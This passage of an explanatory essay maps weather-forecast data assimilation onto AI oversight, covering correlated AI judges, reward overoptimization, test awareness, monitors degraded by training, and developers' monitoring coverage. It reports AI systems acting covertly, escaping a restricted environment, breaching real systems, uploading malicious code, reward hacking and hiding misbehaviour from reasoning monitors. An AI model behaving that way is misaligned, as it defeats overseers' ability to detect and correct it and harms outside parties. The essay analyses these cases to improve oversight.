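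In filtering terms, OpenAI expected an improvement, received a measurement that contradicted this, and gave that measurement a gain close to zero. But a filter diverges because its estimate of its own error is too small for it to respond to any new data, while OpenAI did respond to its newest data, the user trials. OpenAI's mistake was how it weighted two kinds of evidence. The numbers were also consistent partly because none of them measured the problem. One of the update's changes was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

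OpenAI also recovered quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and changed the standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Particle Filters*, a tutorial on a related family of filters, calls restarting the filter the easiest way to recover from divergence, if someone can detect the divergence. OpenAI's rollback was similar, except that it reset the system itself, while restarting a filter resets only its estimate of the system.

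The episode is weak evidence about how much weight testers' doubts should get in general. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of earlier updates that felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine. If there were many, giving such remarks a high gain would delay a lot of harmless releases. OpenAI nevertheless committed to blocking launches on such evidence, even when user trials look good.

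### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Overseers often ask several AI models to judge the same output and treat agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. The panel then serves as an ensemble, and the judges' disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the panel will be overconfident, like a collapsed ensemble.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, counting only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. This correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers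 controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model, for instance, rated a small Qwen model as correct more often than it did a larger, more accurate Llama model.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, but accurate models had similar errors even when their companies and designs differed.

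A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

- effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the effective number of votes was 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed strongly, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

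This problem appears to persist in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each of which was 91 to 93 percent accurate on a standard set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

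Those results also show where the comparison with an ensemble fails. The mixed panel had more independent evidence, but its majority verdict was right less often, 91.5 percent of the time compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. An ensemble's spread is supposed to represent uncertainty, so a spread that is too narrow is a fault in itself. Judges mainly need to be right, so a few accurate judges with similar errors can be better than many independent but inaccurate ones.

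Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this trade-off. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

- p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will accept 5.5 percent of the false claims. That share rises to 9 percent if each judge accepts 30 percent, even if their errors are uncorrelated. In one test that read the models' verdicts from internal signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose slightly.

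Ensemble members and AI judges are also alike for different reasons. Ensemble members become alike during the forecast, as the model's dynamics push them toward the same growing errors. AI judges are already alike when they start work, perhaps because companies train them on similar data, though none of these studies establishes the reason. A forecaster can widen an ensemble by moving its members apart, but adding random noise to a judge's verdicts can't make its errors more independent without also making it less accurate.

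### Corrections with unmeasured side effects

The false corrections in Gottwald and Majda's experiment may have a counterpart in emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. If we treat the AI as the forecast, examples of insecure code are measurements of how it should write code, but training on them also changes its answers on unrelated subjects.

The strength of that link plays the role of P₁ᵢ. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal signals before and after narrow training in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* The signals shifted in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, which fits the idea that the affected behaviors share an internal cause.

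However, the link between behaviors in a language model is real. In the five-variable experiment, the covariance arose by chance because the ensemble had only six members, and a larger ensemble removed it. Studying a language model more closely might show an overseer that training on code will affect other answers, but it wouldn't prevent that. Overseers of AI may usually make the opposite mistake and assume that a link is zero because nobody has measured it.

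The models in these experiments also didn't diverge catastrophically, though they misbehaved in some of their answers. Catastrophic divergence needs many cycles, each starting from the previous bad correction. Repeated retraining could in principle work this way, but a single round of narrow training can't show whether it does.

Researchers also chose the bad examples on purpose, so they were not trying to correct anything. The GPT-4o update is a better example of an intended improvement with a side effect. OpenAI made several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

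### Inflation and localization for AI oversight

For an overseer, inflation would mean staying less certain about a system than the accumulated test results suggest. One simple way to do this is to count results less as they age. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 random conversations a month and never finds misbehavior. After a year, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.5 in 100,000 on the rate of misbehavior. If each month's results instead count 20 percent less with every month that passes, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 50,000 conversations, and the upper limit never falls below about 6 in 100,000. A new bad result would then change the overseer's beliefs more. The discount should probably be much larger after retraining than in a month without it, because old tests are weaker evidence about new weights.

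As in adaptive inflation, an overseer could look for signs of overconfidence that don't require knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues found one such sign for AI judges. They gave pairs of models two opposite claims, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and an overseer can count such cases without an answer key. This check revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It can't reveal the rest, in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

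Hossain and colleagues tried something close to inflation by giving less credit to agreement among judges with similar errors. Their score divides the number of judges in the majority by the square root of the sum of all the correlations among them, counting each judge's correlation with itself as 1. Three judges with pairwise correlations of 0.56 score 3 / √6.36, or 1.19, while two independent judges score 2 / √2, or 1.41, so the smaller majority counts as stronger evidence. They used the score to decide which verdicts to keep, and needed a small set of trusted answers to estimate the correlations. They recommend it only for cases where most of the judges fail together, not as a general method. When they had a program select the best voting rule for eight other datasets, it selected a plain majority every time.

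Overseers could apply localization to their own beliefs by not treating a model's good results on coding tests as evidence about its medical advice unless someone had shown that the two are correlated. Developers could also apply it to training by trying to keep a correction from spreading to unrelated behavior. Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose, although some prompts can still elicit the misalignment.

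Forecasters can use distance on a map to decide what to localize, since errors in places far apart are rarely related over a few hours. AI behaviors have no comparable measure of distance, and few people would have guessed that training on poisonous fish recipes would affect answers about fishing trips. Zhang and colleagues' work suggests one way to start developing such a measure. They could predict to some extent, from models' internal signals before narrow training, how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this works more widely, developers could estimate a correction's side effects before making it.

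Strict localization would be undesirable in training even with a good map. Developers can't write examples for every situation, so they rely on safety training to spread to prompts they didn't anticipate. Blocking every distant effect of a correction would also block this useful spread.

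## When the measurements themselves are biased

Inflation and localization help a filter that gives its forecast too much weight, but both assume that measurement errors average out to zero, which isn't true of many satellite instruments. An instrument might read half a degree too warm all year, or the observation operator that converts temperature into radiation might be slightly wrong. Forecasters call such a systematic error a bias, and averaging more readings doesn't remove it.

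Weather forecasters can't just ignore biased satellites, because satellite measurements of radiation improve global forecasts more than any other type of observation, according to *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025).

### How forecasters correct a satellite

Many weather centers use variational bias correction, in which the assimilation program estimates an instrument's bias together with the state of the atmosphere. For each satellite channel, the correction is a constant plus terms that depend on factors such as the type of air mass. Each term has a coefficient that the program updates at every cycle.

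In the earlier example, the town's background temperature is 10 degrees, with a variance of 4. A satellite reads 13 degrees, with a random error variance of 1. Its estimated bias is zero, with a variance of 4. The innovation of 3 degrees could mean that the air is warmer than forecast or that the satellite reads too high. The program divides the innovation in proportion to the variances, so it raises both the temperature and the bias estimate by 4/9 of 3, or about 1.3 degrees, and attributes the rest to random error.

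Forecasters can add an anchor observation, which is a measurement they trust without correction, such as a thermometer with an error variance of 1. For the same satellite reading, the program's estimates then also depend on the thermometer. If it reads 10, the program attributes 2.1 degrees of the innovation to the satellite's bias and only 0.4 to the air. If it reads 13, the temperature estimate rises to 12.5 and the bias estimate is 0.4.

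### How the model's error gets into the readings

Without anchors, the program can compare the satellite only with the forecast. Suppose the air is at 10 degrees, the forecasts average 11 and the satellite readings average 12. The readings average 1 degree above the forecasts, so the program subtracts 1 from every reading. The readings now average 11, which matches the forecasts but is still a degree too high, because the correction includes the forecast model's error.

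Eyre (2016), in *Observation bias correction schemes in data assimilation systems*, studied this effect in a system with one variable. The slides Eyre (2017), in *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes*, summarize the results. Left alone, the model would settle at a state with a bias of m, and each forecast moves a fraction α of the way there. The anchors have a weight of w in the analysis, and the forecaster corrects all other observations to agree with the background on average. In the long run,

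- forecast bias = m × γ / (γ + w), where γ = α / (1 − α)

Suppose m is 3 degrees, γ is 0.1 and w is 0.2. The forecast bias is then 1 degree. Each cycle, the anchors remove a fifth of it, leaving 0.8. The next forecast moves one eleventh of the remaining distance to 3, which adds 0.2 and brings the bias back to 1. The corrected satellite observations don't affect this balance because they match the forecast.

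The table keeps the total weight of the observations at 0.4 and changes only how much of it belongs to anchors.

| Weight of anchors | Weight of corrected satellites | Forecast bias if corrected against the forecast | Forecast bias if corrected against the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Variational bias correction belongs in the last column. It does slightly better because the analysis already includes the anchors. Eyre chose the values in the second row to resemble the British Met Office's global system. The result suggests that the system's forecasts keep about 0.3 of the model's bias, more than Eyre had expected. Adding satellites can make the bias worse if it reduces the anchors' share of the weight. Without anchors, the satellites can still correct random errors, but they don't reduce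 the bias.

The most important anchors are weather balloons and radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere affects signals from navigation satellites. Most balloons are launched from populated regions. Radio occultation covers the globe but became common only in 2006. Both have small biases, and forecasters usually correct the balloon readings separately.

Fowler and colleagues show that the timing of anchors matters too. In 4D-Var, the model's bias accumulates during the assimilation window, so an anchor near the end shows more of that bias and helps the program separate it from the satellite's bias. But a very precise anchor at the end can also worsen the estimate of the starting state, because the program may change the starting state to compensate for an error that arose later.

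The benefit of anchors is hard to measure. Fowler and colleagues found that a widely used score for the value of observations is unreliable when the forecast model has an uncorrected bias. The evidence for variational bias correction has a similar limitation. When the Met Office introduced it in 2016, the error in one-day forecasts of a standard pressure-level height fell by 7.1 percent in the northern hemisphere. But the Met Office calculated this error against its own analysis, and that comparison can't detect a bias that the forecast and the analysis share.

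### What innovation statistics can test

Forecasters look for bias in the innovations. If a Kalman filter has the right model and the right error sizes, its innovations average zero, and successive ones are unrelated. Their variance equals the background variance plus the measurement error variance, which is 4 + 1 = 5 for the town's thermometer. The average of 100 innovations should therefore typically be within about 0.2 degrees of zero, and an average of 1 degree would be strong evidence of a fault. Dee's *Bias and data assimilation* describes another clear symptom of bias, which is corrections that persistently average above or below zero.

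These statistics don't show whether the bias is in the instruments or the model. Dee explains in *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation* that without a true reference, no general method can separate the two unless forecasters make further assumptions. They have good reason to attribute the bias to the model when measurements from several independent instruments differ from it in a similar way and a known weakness of the model would explain the pattern.

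An average of zero can also be misleading. After bias correction, the average is near zero because the forecaster adjusted the readings to make it so. A model that is 2 degrees too warm in summer and 2 degrees too cold in winter also has an average error of zero over the year. Partly for this reason, researchers increasingly train neural networks to predict the correction from the forecast state instead of applying the same correction everywhere.

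The hardest limit is what the instruments don't measure. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, analyzes a linear forecast model with a constant bias. Repeatedly measuring the average correction and subtracting it from the model's bias eventually makes the average innovation zero. Bach proves that this removes all the bias that any method could identify from the same observations.

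An error can remain hidden when two faults in a model cancel each other. Suppose the next v is 0.9v + 0.1h, the next h is 0.5h, and a sensor reads only v. A faulty model adds 0.5 to h at every step, so its h stays too high by 1. That fault alone would show in the innovations, because it raises the forecast of v by 0.1. But if the model also subtracts 0.1 from v at every step, its forecasts of v are as good as those of a correct model. This system passes Kálmán's test, but the test assumes that the engineer knows the correct equations, and here the model's equations are wrong.

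In a nonlinear system, two such faults might cancel in some states but not others, and Bach notes that varied conditions can therefore expose them. This is another reason for overseers to vary their tests, though the result doesn't show how much variety is enough.

An overseer of an AI system can calculate an innovation by comparing the number of flags a monitor raises with the number predicted. Suppose the overseer expects 60 cases of misbehavior a week and expects the monitor to catch half of them. If the monitor raises 30 flags, the count matches the prediction, but it would also match if there were 100 cases and the monitor caught only 30 percent. To tell these possibilities apart, the overseer needs some cases whose true status is known from another source.

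### Reward models whose errors grow

A reward model is also a biased instrument, but its bias changes as developers use it. Training favors answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Clymer and colleagues mention that language models trained too long on a fixed reward model learn to use high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family". Developers therefore limit the number of training steps.

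Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The gold score followed one of two formulas:

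- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)
- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, the gold score under best-of-n sampling rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not know when to stop. With larger reward models, the gold score rose further before it fell.

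A KL penalty limits d, but the developer still needs an independent measurement to find the best value of d. In this experiment, the gold model provided that measurement.

Newer experiments show the same pattern with better models. Kenton and colleagues, for example, needed the correct answers as an anchor to detect that accuracy was falling. But when Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about long stories, they found that the decline doesn't appear in every training run.

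### What can anchor an AI judge?

Unlike math problems, many of the tasks that companies now give to AI don't have correct answers. If one AI model labels the training data and a similar model judges the results, the two can agree because they share a bias, just as satellite data corrected to match a biased forecast will agree with that forecast.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares AI models' work with that of staff at Epoch AI, a research group. It reports that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had relied only on the models' judgments, it would have concluded that the AI work was better.

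An earlier round shows how a human anchor can catch an error of interpretation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had mistaken an error in its test setup for a limitation of the models, and a second AI that made the same mistake would have confirmed the finding.

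Better models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues. More capable models did not show less preference for their own work, and sometimes showed more. However, the size of the preference seems to depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. But a judge's trained character did change its scores for identical stories, so a judge can be biased without favoring its own work.

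Overseers have some anchors. Programs can check proofs and exact answers, experts with enough time can examine a complete record of the work, and users sometimes find faults when they rely on the result. Like weather balloons, these checks are unevenly distributed, because people use them mostly where checking is easy. Human experts also have biases, and the CUDA example showed how an evaluator who sees only part of the record can reward concealment.

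Eyre's table suggests watching how much weight the anchors have, as well as how many there are. If a developer keeps 1,000 human-graded examples and increases the AI-graded ones from 1,000 to 99,000, the human share falls from half to 1 percent. The developer could give each human grade more weight, but that would also magnify the graders' random errors. By analogy with the timing result, it may help to collect new human grades after several rounds of training on AI labels, when any bias from those labels has had time to accumulate.

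### When the system responds to the test

A language model can sometimes tell from its prompt that it is being tested, and this can affect what it does, whereas the atmosphere behaves the same whether or not a satellite is passing overhead.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But o3's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

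Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 4 percent of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested. Its misbehavior rate in tests would be 0.4 percent, a tenth of the rate in real use.

Believing it is being tested could also make a model behave worse. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

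Anthropic initially took this reasoning as evidence that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It later decided that this claim was too strong to base on the model's own statements. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

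The researchers then restarted the run from earlier points and edited what the model saw. At one of these points, when they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. But the share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at roughly 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22 percent of runs. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor guide to its actions until the evidence became unambiguous.

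The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the question came as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Asking a model about its beliefs is therefore another measurement whose bias the overseer doesn't know.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real situations.

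Forecasters can subtract a bias that stays roughly constant, but an overseer can't subtract the effect of a model's awareness of being tested, because that effect isn't fixed. This awareness seems to have made o3 more careful, and it may have made Mythos 5 less careful.

### What training does to a monitor

Retraining can permanently change a measurement. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning contains some sign of what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained a model with a penalty for reasoning that such a monitor flagged. A little of this training could improve behavior, but with too much, the model kept misbehaving and its reasoning no longer showed it. The monitor then flagged less reasoning partly because it had become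 worse at detecting misbehavior.

Reasoning can mislead a monitor in other ways. Anthropic found that one type of reasoning monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real systems were involved. The monitor would have caught the other two incidents Anthropic tested. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal its actions.

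Clymer and colleagues built a toy model of how training could make a detector less reliable. One of its four parameters is the detector's bias, which is added to the AI's true alignment to give the reading. If an AI is 80 percent aligned and the bias is 10 points, the detector reads 90 percent. Random nudges sometimes make the AI less aligned, and training responds by raising the reading. Each correction does this partly by improving the AI's alignment and partly by increasing the detector's bias.

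In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a nudge lowers alignment from 100 to 90 percent, and the detector reads 90. Training brings the reading back to 100 by adding 9 points of real alignment and 1 point of bias, which leaves the model 99 percent aligned. After 20 such nudges and corrections, the detector still reads 100, but alignment has fallen to 80 percent.

This is very similar to variational bias correction without an anchor. In both cases, a program adjusts the state and the instrument's bias together until the reading matches its reference. The reading alone can't show how much of the adjustment went to each. Forecasters can limit changes to the bias estimate by giving it a small background variance, which penalizes large changes.

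Clymer and colleagues consider a similar constraint for AI. A lie detector might depend on internal signals that the model also needs for other tasks, such as writing code. Distorting those signals would make the model worse at those tasks, which would put some pressure on training to preserve them. When they added a penalty for detector bias to the toy model, alignment no longer fell to zero, and with a large enough penalty the model stayed aligned. In the simplified example, if the penalty removes a tenth of the bias between corrections, the bias levels off at about 11 points and alignment stays near 89 percent.

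The result therefore depends on how much of each correction goes into the detector and how much harm that does. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. In the toy model, developers also never recalibrate the detector, although in practice they could do so with cases whose true status they know.

### Keeping measurements accurate

One way to handle this problem is to keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result. Weather centers can similarly give a new satellite's readings zero weight at first and compare them with the forecast, so the readings can't influence the forecast they are used to check.

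There is some evidence that improvements from training on one set of tests can carry over to held-out tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, and improve those methods using several safety tests. The best methods also reduced the problems on a held-out test and in longer simulated conversations, and they worked on larger models. This suggests that the training did more than teach the models to pass particular tests. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and a model could also recognize a held-out test as a test.

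Developers can also weaken a held-out monitor by using it to choose which model to release. Suppose 10 percent of candidate models have a hidden fault, and the monitor catches 80 percent of the faulty models and raises no false alarms. If each candidate comes from a separate training run, about 2 percent of those that pass will have the fault, however many the developer rejects. But if the training method always produces the fault, 20 percent of the candidates will still pass, and a developer who keeps trying will soon release one. Repeated rejections are evidence that the method itself is faulty, so the developer has to count them.

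Interpretability provides measurements that don't depend on what a model writes. In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic used tools that translate internal signals into words and found weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its internal confidence. But one of the tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic placed more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

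These tools also need a reference outside the model they examine. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes an experiment with AI tools that describe a model's internal signals in words. Researchers made one tool from a model with a planted quirk about Italian food, another from a model with a quirk about submarines, and a third from a model with neither. On models with the submarine quirk, the submarine tool's detection accuracy was about 0.03, while the other two scored near 0.7. The Italian-food tool also did worst on its own quirk, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.65 for the tool without a quirk. Both tools probably did poorly on their own quirks because they treated them as normal.

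That result creates a difficult choice, because a model's close relative may also be the best at predicting its behavior. Garg cites evidence that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, and warns that the monitor with the most information about a model may share its blind spots. Using two tools, one made from the model itself and one from an unrelated model, might help, because people could investigate the cases where the tools disagree.

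The third reply is to keep some signals, especially written reasoning, out of training altogether. Baker and colleagues recommend not training strongly on the reasoning, even though this means giving up a way to improve behavior. This doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so training on answers alone can still change how a model reasons.

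An overseer can also act on a flag without training the model against it. Blocking an action or suspending access doesn't teach the model to avoid the monitor. When a fault requires retraining, developers can look for the part of training that rewarded it. Anthropic says it is now working harder to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. The monitor can then provide an independent check on whether the repair worked.

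## What current monitoring and retraining can see and change

Before relying on a new instrument, an assimilation engineer would want to know what it measures, how much of the system it covers, how late its readings arrive and how often they are wrong. In 2026, OpenAI published enough about its monitoring to answer some of these questions about it.

### What developers measure

OpenAI's activation probes read a model's internal signals at every token it writes. When a probe reacts, the system passes the case to AI investigators, which examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

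These monitors read much more than an agent's final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they read the model's written reasoning than when they read only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning made monitoring easier. But in *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that monitoring written reasoning is becoming steadily less effective.

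Google DeepMind has also developed probes. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, describes probes as a practical part of leading developers' safeguards, but the systems it covers look for people misusing a model, not for a model acting against its developers' intentions. In Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattacks, known attacks still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method. A probe's error rate on misuse doesn't carry over to misalignment, so developers have to measure the two separately. Some evidence suggests that probes can detect misalignment too. The interpretability company Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, and built probes to detect it (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

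Coverage matters as much as the quality of the monitor. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test that found gaps in coverage, including reinforcement learning runs that were not monitored when the test began. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every training run in which a model used tools.

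In August OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol models. For Astra, a stronger model, OpenAI required monitoring whenever it used tools. OpenAI says that by October the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These rules depend on a model's assessed capability, so a model whose abilities OpenAI underestimated could get less monitoring than it needs.

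Suppose a monitor covers 90 percent of an agent's runs and catches 90 percent of the misbehavior in them. If misbehavior is equally common in all runs, the monitor catches 81 percent of all misbehavior. But if half of all misbehavior happens in the runs it doesn't cover, it catches only 45 percent, and even a perfect monitor of the same runs would catch only 50 percent.

| Measurement | What it covers | When results arrive | Known weakness |
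|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Situations somebody thought to write | Before release | The model may recognize a test |
| Simulated deployment | Conversations like those of earlier users | Before release | Badly underestimated calculator hacking |
| Activation probes | Every token in monitored runs | While the model writes | Training can change the signals |
| AI investigators | Cases the probes pass on | Alert within 30 minutes, as a target | They don't receive what the probes miss |
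| Review of old runs | Runs with a saved record | Weeks or months later | Too late to prevent harm |

### Catch rates and false alarms

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation of the activity it monitors. Monitoring in layers limits this overhead, because a probe that uses little computation can check everything and pass only a small share to investigators that use much more.

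Suppose an agent completes a million runs, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 90 of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 10,000. An AI investigator then keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones. People receive about 181 reports, of which 81 are real. Of the 19 harmful runs that go unreported, the probe missed ten and the investigator dismissed nine. A perfect investigator would raise the number caught only to 90, so engineers need to know each layer's error rate to decide which one to improve.

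OpenAI's August description includes a target for speed and an estimate of cost, but no catch rate. Anthropic's analysis of its cybersecurity incidents found that a reasoning monitor would have caught two out of three. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 99 percent. In assimilation terms, the overseer has readings but knows little about R, the variance of their errors.

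### From a flag to a response

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which should help OpenAI avoid repeating its mistake with GPT-4o, when it discounted its testers' doubts.

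OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards between research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

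Even if OpenAI meets its targets, a serious case that needs human judgment could take an hour to stop. In one internal test, a long-running model needed only an hour to find a weakness in its restricted environment, and it then submitted its results to a public GitHub page. OpenAI had told it to post them only to the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. OpenAI closed the submission quickly but could not take back the method, a harmless improvement in training a small model. Other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

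The delay was far longer when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

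| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

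OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. Weather centers do something similar when they reanalyze old observations with a newer assimilation system. A reanalysis can greatly improve the estimate of a past state and help improve later forecasts, but it comes too late to improve the forecasts people relied on at the time.

Better sensors would have shortened only part of the 83-day delay before OpenAI's email, because more than a third of it came after the company's security team had already documented the incident. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the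 agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or had kept its access.

Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of concerning behavior from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

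### How forecasters find out what a sensor is worth

Weather centers measure an instrument's value by withholding its data. They run the assimilation system twice over the same weeks, once with every observation and once without that instrument's, and compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. An instrument looks less valuable in this test when similar ones remain. In the earlier example, the town's background temperature had an error variance of 4, and one thermometer with a variance of 1 reduced it to 0.8. A second thermometer of the same quality would reduce it to 0.44. Withholding either one would then raise the variance only from 0.44 to 0.8, while withholding both would raise it to 4.

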